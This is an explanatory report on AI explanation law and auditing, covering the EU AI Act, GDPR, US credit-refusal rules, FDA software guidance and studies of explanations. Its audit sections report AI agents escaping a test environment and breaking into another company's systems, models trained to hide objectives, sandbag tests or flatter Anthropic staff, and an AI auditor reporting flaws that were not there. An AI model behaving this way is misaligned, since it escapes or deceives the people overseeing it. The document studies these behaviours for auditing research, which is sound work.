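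Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the lender must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. It can do both without explaining how the model works. For example, it might answer that the officer relied on a score of 0.2 and refused the loan mainly because of the applicant's debt. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation, so an applicant whose refusal was fully automated would normally use the GDPR.

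### Reasons for refusal in the United States and South Korea

US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

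A US lender could not meet its legal duty to explain a rejection by telling the applicant that their score of 0.2 is below the cutoff of 0.5. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the part of the rule that says it is insufficient to state that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is again a requirement of faithfulness. However, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant can't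 see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB doubts that listing more than four reasons would help the applicant.

The sample refusal form in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has boxes for "Length of employment" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". A lender could meet its duty to give reasons by ticking both, as long as those were its real reasons. The applicant would not learn how much less debt was needed, or that fixing only one of the problems would not be enough.

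Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to report. The commentary accepts two ways of picking them from a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

Suppose the lender uses the points table described earlier, which gave the refused applicant −1 against a pass mark of 2. With invented but possible averages, the two methods give different answers:

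| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | none |
| Savings | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Debt | −2 | −0.67 | 1.33 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Time in job | −2 | −0.67 | 1.33 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

A lender that reports two reasons would name debt and time in the job under the first method, and debt and savings under the second. Both pairs of reasons are faithful to the points table, and the commentary permits both methods.

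A black-box model doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender would probably use a post-hoc attribution method such as SHAP, which also compares an applicant with an average. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it includes no test of similarity for models that don't score factors separately. Attribution methods often differ on which inputs mattered most, so a lender may struggle to show that the reasons it gave were the real ones.

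CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault quotes its central point, that a lender cannot justify breaking the rules by saying that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with a later one on the proper use of the sample forms, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

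Regulation B stayed the same after the CFPB withdrew the circulars. Its commentary contains no exception for complex models, and under its appendix, lenders still should not tick the closest reason on the form if it isn't the factor they used. A lender that uses a black-box model therefore has the same duty as before, but applicants can no longer cite the CFPB's plainest statement that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from that duty.

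South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, treats loan screening as a use of "high-impact" AI. The businesses responsible must have a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, its training data. Because the Act requires this only as far as is technically feasible, a Korean lender might argue that its model is too complex to explain, which the CJEU has ruled out as a defense in the EU.

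### What professional users must receive

The loan officer, by contrast, is entitled to information that is more about the system in general than about any one applicant. Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

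These are global explanations. Article 13's wording on explaining individual outputs is more cautious. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A developer could read this as permission to sell a black box with no explanation feature, provided the officer can still interpret the score and use it properly. The Article does not require an inherently interpretable model or any particular post-hoc method.

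Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior officer who needs a manager's signature to depart from the score would probably not meet that standard.

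In the United States, an explanation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as a patient's records, and it must support or advise a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

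The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains this last condition. Developers should describe in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits, what information it needs, how its logic works, and what data and testing support it. Clinicians should also be able to see when relevant patient information is missing. The FDA does not ask for the model's weights, so a black box is not automatically excluded, but a developer who can't tell clinicians what a recommendation is based on will struggle to meet the condition. Software for urgent decisions generally fails it because the clinician has no time to review the recommendation.

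The 2026 revision made this condition more important by relaxing another one. The FDA previously treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now intends not to enforce its device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A pneumonia risk model that works from patient records and shows the doctor its graphs might therefore not be regulated as a device. A program that draws heatmaps on chest X-rays would be, however good its explanations, because it analyses images. Software that fails the test is still legal, but its developer must follow the FDA's rules for devices, which gives companies a commercial reason to explain their recommendations.

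### What inspectors can see

Under the AI Act, developers must explain a model's design mainly to regulators. Article 11 requires them to write technical documentation before they sell a high-risk system. This documentation must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. If documents and testing are not enough to settle whether a system complies, the authorities can also ask for its source code.

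The GDPR similarly entitles data protection authorities to all the information they need for their work. Their staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so a company has less reason to withhold a trade secret from them than from an applicant.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement resembles the audit trail that Shneiderman recommends but is looser. The log must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, so a lender might comply without storing the completed form, the model version and the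 officer's decision together.

Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, while banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. If an applicant complains a year later, the logs may therefore be available only if financial record-keeping rules required the bank to keep them that long.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers. The Office can inspect premises, appoint outside auditors, and order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. These powers mostly cover systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms. National authorities still oversee a lender's own scoring model. A national body that enforces equality law can obtain documents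 about that model through the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for AI products), which must request them from the lender or developer if necessary. This access could help an applicant who suspects discrimination.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of the AI Act's explanation duties do not yet apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 13 and 14 but not Article 86.

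| Article | Who benefits | Start for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring | Start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logs | Inspectors and the organisation using the system | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| 13, information for users | Professional users | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| 14, human oversight | Professional users | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
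| 86, explanation of a decision | The person affected | August 2, 2026 | Not covered |

On paper, the refused applicant has had a right to an explanation under Article 86 since August 2, 2026. That right is doubtful for now, partly because Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in a postponed section. A lender could therefore argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet.

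The other obstacle is Article 111, which exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed duties begin, unless their design changes significantly from that date. The exemption covers the whole Act except its rules on prohibited practices, so it appears to include Article 86. A scoring model that a lender uses in December 2026 is one of these older systems. If the lender never changes the design significantly, the applicant might not gain the right in December 2027 either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline.

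The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching certain listed duties, including the lender's obligations under Article 26. Article 86 is not on the list, so for most lenders the penalty for ignoring it depends on national law.

The Act's transparency rules in Article 50 did take effect on time, on August 2 (Kowalski, 2026). They require, for example, that chatbots tell people they are dealing with AI, but they do not require anyone to explain a refusal. For now, an applicant in the EU should rely mainly on the GDPR and ask the lender which data it used and what would have changed the result. An applicant in the United States can ask for the specific reasons and would probably receive two short phrases.

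### What the rules assume about people

The CJEU reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. That seems right, but people who receive an explanation may not understand it, and those who do may still not contest a wrong decision. For example, an applicant who reads that high debt lowered their score may accept a mistaken refusal because the reason sounds sensible. Applicants have more to do under Regulation B, because they have to work out what went wrong and what to do about it from a phrase such as "length of employment".

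The rules for professionals rely on them to be vigilant. Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that people who know about automation bias and can interpret an output will notice when it is wrong and be willing to override it. The FDA's test similarly treats the ability to review a recommendation as protection against relying on it, although a busy clinician may never open the explanation. Whether explanations protect people from a system's errors has to be tested. The Act requires oversight to be effective, but Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors overseers should catch.

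The inspection powers rest on the assumption that an authority with enough documents can tell a true explanation from a false one. In CK's case the Vienna court had an obvious clue, because the company had reported a very good score to someone it had rated as not creditworthy. If the company had sent CK a low score and a plausible but false reason for it, the court would have had much less cause for suspicion.

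## Can an auditor rely on explanations?

Auditors of AI systems have four main tasks: testing for unlawful discrimination, checking whether a system performs equally well for different groups, reconstructing what happened after an incident, and looking for behaviour that the developer has missed or hidden. For the first three, auditors rely mainly on test results and records. They have the best reason to want an explanation of how a model works for the fourth, but the evidence that such explanations help them is mixed.

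### A gap that the explanation misses

Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who has spent at least two years in their current job and refuses everyone else. It does not use the applicant's sex. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, 600 men and 400 women meet this requirement, perhaps because more of the women have recently returned from a career break. The lender therefore approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

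A feature attribution gives sex a value of zero for every applicant. The zero is correct, because changing an applicant's sex would not change the decision. But an auditor who took it as proof of equal treatment would miss the gap, which appears as soon as someone divides one approval rate by the other:

$$\frac{0.40}{0.60}\approx 0.67$$

Women are two thirds as likely as men to get the loan. The auditor can calculate this without any explanation, but needs to know the applicants' sex, which the lender may never have recorded. The auditor also needs enough applicants. In a random sample of 50 men and 50 women, a gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true gap could be close to zero. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 4 points.

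An explanation becomes useful when the auditor wants to know which input is responsible for the gap. An applicant's Shapley values add up to the difference between that applicant's result and the average. The auditor can therefore average each input's values separately for men and for women, and the differences between the two averages, added up over all inputs, equal the whole gap. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the overall average here is 0.5. The value for time in the job averages +0.1 among men and −0.1 among women, which accounts for all 20 points of the gap.

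On a real form, several inputs might each account for part of the gap, and attribution methods often disagree about inputs that carry overlapping information. The auditor should therefore treat the largest difference as a lead and test it. In this example, the auditor could give every applicant the same time in the job and run the model again, and the gap would disappear.

Whether the gap is unlawful depends on the law and often on whether time in the job helps to predict repayment. The auditor needs repayment records to check whether it does.

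### Accuracy and incidents

An auditor also needs records to compare a model's performance across groups. If the model predicts repayment correctly for 90% of men and 75% of women, no explanation of a single decision will contain those figures. The lender's records show whether approved applicants repaid, but neither the records nor an explanation can show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

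After an incident, the first question is what the system did. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions they had agreed with the company in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

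An audit trail would show investigators each step such agents took. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that agents choose for themselves which tools to call and in what order, and that an explanation written afterwards cannot reliably recover that path. To learn why an agent took a step, investigators would want to put the model back in the same situation and vary the details. The three researchers at OpenAI could not do this with the main model.

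### What an auditor can see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access. With query access, which they call black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access lets auditors train the model further and examine its internals, including its weights and the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's test results.

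The most independent auditors tend to have the least access to the AI systems they audit. Outside researchers can often only query a system, while a company's own teams may have full access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough to audit a system. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so they may not know which one blocked a harmful answer. Explanations built from queries alone are also often misleading.

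Access to a model's internals could also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor who questions the model can only collect examples in which it does or doesn't flatter them. But if nobody could tell from the internals whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. The test is less helpful if the internals do reveal the user's politics, since the model might not use that information, and the auditor would have to go back to asking questions.

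Access to training data and documents also helps auditors. Researchers found hateful material and images of child abuse in widely used training datasets only because they could examine the data. A developer's internal test results can point an auditor to weaknesses that outsiders would take months to find.

Developers resist giving this access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or hosting the auditors in a secure room on site, much as nuclear facilities host international inspectors.

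*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on queries, treating query access as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that queries work on any kind of model and show how the system would actually behave. They show this only if the company answers with the model it actually uses.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much each resource helps. They trained small neural networks as auditors, varying the networks' size, their access to the audited model's internals and the number of queries they could make. The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Seeing the internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. With a reasonably large auditor network, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This fits the loan example, in which the auditor can estimate the gap from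 the approval decisions alone and mainly needs more of them.

The second task was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query. An auditor network given only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Its average AUC rose to about 0.69 (0.5 is chance) when it also received the model's raw score and all its internal layers.

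In the third task, the networks had to detect lies told by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no internals, they reached an AUC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. On kinds of lie they had not trained on, however, even the networks with the most data and access averaged only 0.67. An auditor should therefore decide how it will use internals before asking for them. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, so their exact figures may not apply to a lender's model.

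### When the lender supplies the explanation

In the loan example, the auditor calculated the attributions. Usually the lender does, and the lender has an interest in avoiding a finding of discrimination. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable as evidence when the parties' interests conflict, because a complicated model has no single correct explanation. Someone has to choose the method, and if several are defensible, the lender can choose the one that nobody will be able to contest.

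US rules accept two methods for picking reasons from a credit score, and these show how this could happen. For the refused applicant described earlier, one method gave debt and time in the job as the reasons, and the other gave debt and savings. A lender that suspects its use of time in the job disadvantages women would prefer to report debt and savings, and every statement in the refusal letter would still be true.

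Other research has shown that providers can also make an explanation look harmless when the model is not. But Bordt and colleagues think the ordinary freedom to choose is enough, even if the provider designs nothing to defeat a particular method.

An auditor can still use the lender's explanation without trusting it, because it commits the lender to claims that the auditor can test. If the lender says that debt was decisive, the auditor can lower the debt figure and see whether the decision changes. This test requires access to the model, which a regulator may have but a refused applicant almost never does.

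### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants could try to check the explanations together by pooling thousands of their refusal and approval letters and looking for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out when this would succeed.

They treat a local explanation as a simple rule $g_x$ together with a region $R_x$ around the applicant $x$ where the rule is supposed to hold. For instance, the lender might state that it refuses people who have between £9,000 and £11,000 of debt and less than two years in the job. The explanation is poor if the lender's model $f$ often disagrees with the rule for other people in the region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of applicants who receive a poor explanation:

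$$L_\gamma=\Pr_{x}\Bigl[\Pr_{x'}\bigl(g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr)\ge\gamma\Bigr]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the rate of disagreement at which an explanation counts as poor. The auditor cannot see the model but has a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation each received.

The answer depends on how many people each explanation covers. Let $\lambda$ be the share of all applicants inside the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any method of auditing, some model and set of explanations will defeat it unless the number of applicants in the sample exceeds

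$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two margins of error that the auditor accepts, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. With a smaller sample, the estimate falls outside the accepted margins at least a third of the time. The number needed therefore grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. They also give a method that succeeds with a sample whose size grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$, apart from minor factors, so large regions do make auditing feasible.

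If a region contains one applicant in a million, a group with 10,000 letters would expect to find 0.01 other people in that region. The group has nobody to compare with the applicant, so it can't tell whether the rule is true or invented.

Regions tend to be tiny when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. Any straight-line explanation for a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model in at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that share is less than one case in a billion.

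They conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it deserves trust, and that the only way forward is an auditor with more access. The proof applies to auditors who have to take the cases they are given. An auditor who can submit invented applications could place as many as needed inside a region. The proof also doesn't cover Shapley values, which have no region or rule to check. Even explanations that pass the check could be misleading in some other way.

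Cryptography offers another way to check an explanation without seeing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a bank that wants to keep its model secret. The bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Later it sends each applicant a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The applicant's software checks the proof. LIME runs the model on randomly altered copies of the application, and the bank and the applicant both contribute to the random numbers so that the bank can't pick copies that suit it.

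A valid proof guarantees that the bank used the same committed model for the decision and the explanation, and that it ran LIME correctly with the agreed settings. For standard LIME on small neural networks, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant needed about a tenth of a second to check it. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, so a proof for a large model would probably take far more computation.

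The proof does not guarantee that LIME describes the model well. It also does not protect against the bank corrupting the model before committing to it, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. It would not have helped with the discrimination in the loan example either, because a flawless proof would confirm that sex had no weight in the decision.

### Do auditors find more when they can look inside?

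Auditors can also produce their own explanations. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does this. They trained eight models to predict what would happen to stroke patients and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. In some copies, a known risk factor appeared to protect patients. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times, using only queries and without knowing which had flaws.

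GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. It also wrote a formula for each model. On average, these formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' risk scores, but they were hard to read, with a median of 128 terms. For two networks, Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights, which raised the share of variation reproduced only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

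GPT-6 Astra's other reports were less reliable. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to meet the threshold, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. Its instructions named the three kinds of planted flaw, and a script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for those kinds found all 24 planted flaws. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a flaw that nobody had thought of.

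Auditing games test whether researchers can find something unexpected that another group has hidden in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and other researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then gave the model to four teams who did not know what the objective was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. This comparison can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

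Another game used models that deliberately did badly on tests. Querying the models was not enough to identify them. Several methods that read the models' internals looked promising, but the auditors tried them only after learning the answers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) say in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game. The game had one team of auditors and ten models, too few to estimate a success rate.

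*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that the researchers could repeat the game thousands of times. They gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit it. Asking the models to explain themselves was nearly useless. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that after the stronger version of this training, the models admitted the behaviour in only about 1% or 2% of cases.

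The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without access to the audited model's internals. Each used a second AI to write many varied prompts, ran them through the audited model and gave the agent the results.

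Five tools did use the models' internals. The table shows how much they changed the agent's success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change with internals tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
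| From example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Access to a model's internals helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users brought up specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, it found features about AI governance and succeeded in 8 of 16. Two of the query tools each led to success in 15 of 16.

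Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped uncover this. The best method was to make the model write the user's messages instead of its own replies. It wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed what its training conversations had been like. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

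The agent sometimes failed even with good evidence. It often used a tool too little or followed a false lead. One tool altered the models' internals to make them more honest, but the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. In other runs, the agent had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. A more capable agent or an experienced person might do better with the same tools.

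Other comparisons are also mixed. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that internals helped an auditor discover a secret that a model had never put into words. But when the auditor asked about the secret directly, writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue worked better. A model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, so its internals may contain no trace of the secret. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used the *AuditBench* models to test methods that compare a model with a reference version. One method made large gains on models that had learned their behaviour from documents but almost none on those that had learned it from conversations.

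Access to a model's internals has sometimes helped auditors beyond what questioning achieved, but better questioning has usually helped more. It is still unclear whether internals help an auditor who has already read the training data, since *AuditBench* did not give its agent that data. In all these games, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, usually with a short burst of extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

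### Certifying performance instead

Afroogh and 48 colleagues propose that society stop relying on post-hoc explanations to justify trust in complex models. They want experts in each field to test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, then certify how well it performs under stated conditions. Doctors have used paracetamol safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials showed that it was effective. Patients rely on the doctor and the pharmacist. Similarly, a loan applicant would rely on a certificate without needing to understand the model.

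They also argue that if a simpler model explained a model completely and faithfully, the original would not be a black box and the explanation would be unnecessary. If the explanation is incomplete, they argue, somebody has to explain how it differs from the model, and so on without end. This argument seems too strict, because an auditor can measure how often a simple formula disagrees with a model, as Liu and Yang did, and use the formula with that error in mind.

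Afroogh and colleagues want developers to keep examining models' internals to find bugs and make the models safer, and they exclude inherently interpretable models from their criticism. They object to presenting an unfaithful explanation to a user or regulator as the reason for a decision.

The main difficulty is that tests cannot cover every case. Casper and colleagues state that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Random sampling is one such assumption, and it shows how much a certificate could promise. If a model makes a serious mistake in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ random cases contain no mistake is

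$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and $n$ at 3,000, this is about 5%. An auditor who finds no mistakes in 3,000 random applications can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A lender that handles a million applications could still make almost 1,000 serious mistakes, and they might all affect one small group of people.

The calculation also assumes that future applicants resemble those in the sample and that the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. A random sample of users would probably have included few people from Anthropic, so it could easily have missed the model that flattered them. Local explanations don't solve this, since each covers even fewer cases than a test does. Understanding how the model works might solve it by ruling out whole classes of failure, but Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet understands large models well enough to do this.

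The comparison with medicine is weaker for software that keeps changing. Paracetamol is the same drug it was during its trials, but a lender may retrain its model every few months. A certificate would have to state which version the experts tested and on which applicants, and the lender would need a new certificate after each significant change.

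## Do explanations improve the decisions of ordinary users?

Unlike an auditor, who can test a model on thousands of cases, a loan officer has to decide on one application at a time whether to follow the model's score. The rules on human oversight are based on the assumption that an explanation helps with that decision. Researchers have mostly tested this assumption by recruiting ordinary people online and paying them a few dollars to judge reviews, incomes or apartment prices with advice from an AI.

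### How to isolate the effect of an explanation

A sound experiment assigns people at random to three groups. One group decides alone, one gets an AI's advice, and one gets the same advice plus an explanation. The researchers use cases whose correct answers they know, so they can count how many decisions each group gets right. To find out what the explanation adds, they have to compare the second and third groups, since the advice alone could make the third group more accurate than the first.

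Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 300 people. Half used census data to judge whether a person had a high income, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. Each explanation was a short rule listing the facts that determined the AI's prediction regardless of the other facts. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

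On the income task, people who received advice did better than people who decided alone, whether or not the advice was explained. The two groups with advice did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). If explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up in 28% of such experiments. Without the group that had unexplained advice, the researchers could easily have credited the explanations with the improvement. On the reoffending task, even the advice had no significant effect.

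People followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, so they had some sense of when the AI was mistaken. Explanations did not significantly improve that sense. Of the 200 people who received advice, only 14 were more accurate than the AI. Thirteen of them were predicting reoffending, ten without explanations and three with them. These numbers are too small to show that explanations made people less likely to outperform the AI.

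### Why ratings and guessing tasks mislead

Many researchers use measures that are easier to collect than the accuracy of people's decisions. They ask people how much they trust a system or how easy it is to understand, or show them an explanation and ask them to guess the AI's output. Cheng and colleagues used a guessing task in their admissions experiment. Guessing tasks force people to study the explanation, which they could ignore when making a real decision.

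Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran both kinds of task with the same material. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers for half of the meals by showing photographs of four similar meals, and for the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. One group of 183 people guessed what the AI would decide. Another group of 102 made the decision themselves, some without explanations or without any advice.

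| | Photographs of similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people guessing the AI's output | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made the decision preferred and trusted the ingredient lists but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. A designer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the worse explanation. The guessing task would not have revealed the problem either, because people guessed equally well with both kinds of explanation.

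Asking people to think aloud can itself change a study's result. When 11 people talked through their decisions, most preferred the photographs, as people in the guessing task had. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations than they otherwise would have.

Ratings are also easy to manipulate. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations hid the bias as when they revealed it.

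The meal experiment is nevertheless one of the more favourable results for explanations. People decided correctly 46% of the time alone, 68% with unexplained advice and 74% with explained advice. The comparison groups were small: 18 people decided alone and 19 received unexplained advice. The test of the six-point gain also seems to have treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as if each came from a different person, which would make the gain look more certain than it was. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

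### Right advice and wrong advice

Overall accuracy can improve while people get worse at catching mistakes. When a decision has only two possible answers, a person with advice can be right in two ways, by following right advice or by overriding wrong advice. If $a$ is the share of advice that is right, $f$ is how often the person follows right advice, and $o$ is how often they override wrong advice, then

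$$\text{accuracy}=a\times f+(1-a)\times o$$

Suppose explanations make a loan officer follow right scores 90% of the time instead of 85%, and override wrong scores only 30% of the time instead of 45%. The effect on accuracy depends on how good the model is:

| Share of scores that are right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 45% = 77% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% |
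| 60% | 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 45% = 69% | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66% |

The officer behaves the same way in both rows. With explanations, the officer lets through 70 of every 100 wrong scores instead of 55. The explanations raise accuracy if the model is right more than 75% of the time and lower it otherwise. A bank that looked only at average accuracy for the better model would conclude that explanations had improved its decisions, although its officers had become worse at catching the model's errors.

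An officer who followed every score from the better model without reading anything would be right 80% of the time, which is higher than either figure in the table. So when an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more often will tend to raise their accuracy, even an empty or false explanation.

### When people and the AI are equally good

Many early successes for explanations came from tasks in which the AI alone was more accurate than people using its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several. In one, people detecting fake hotel reviews were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate when the AI gave them advice with explanations, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate.

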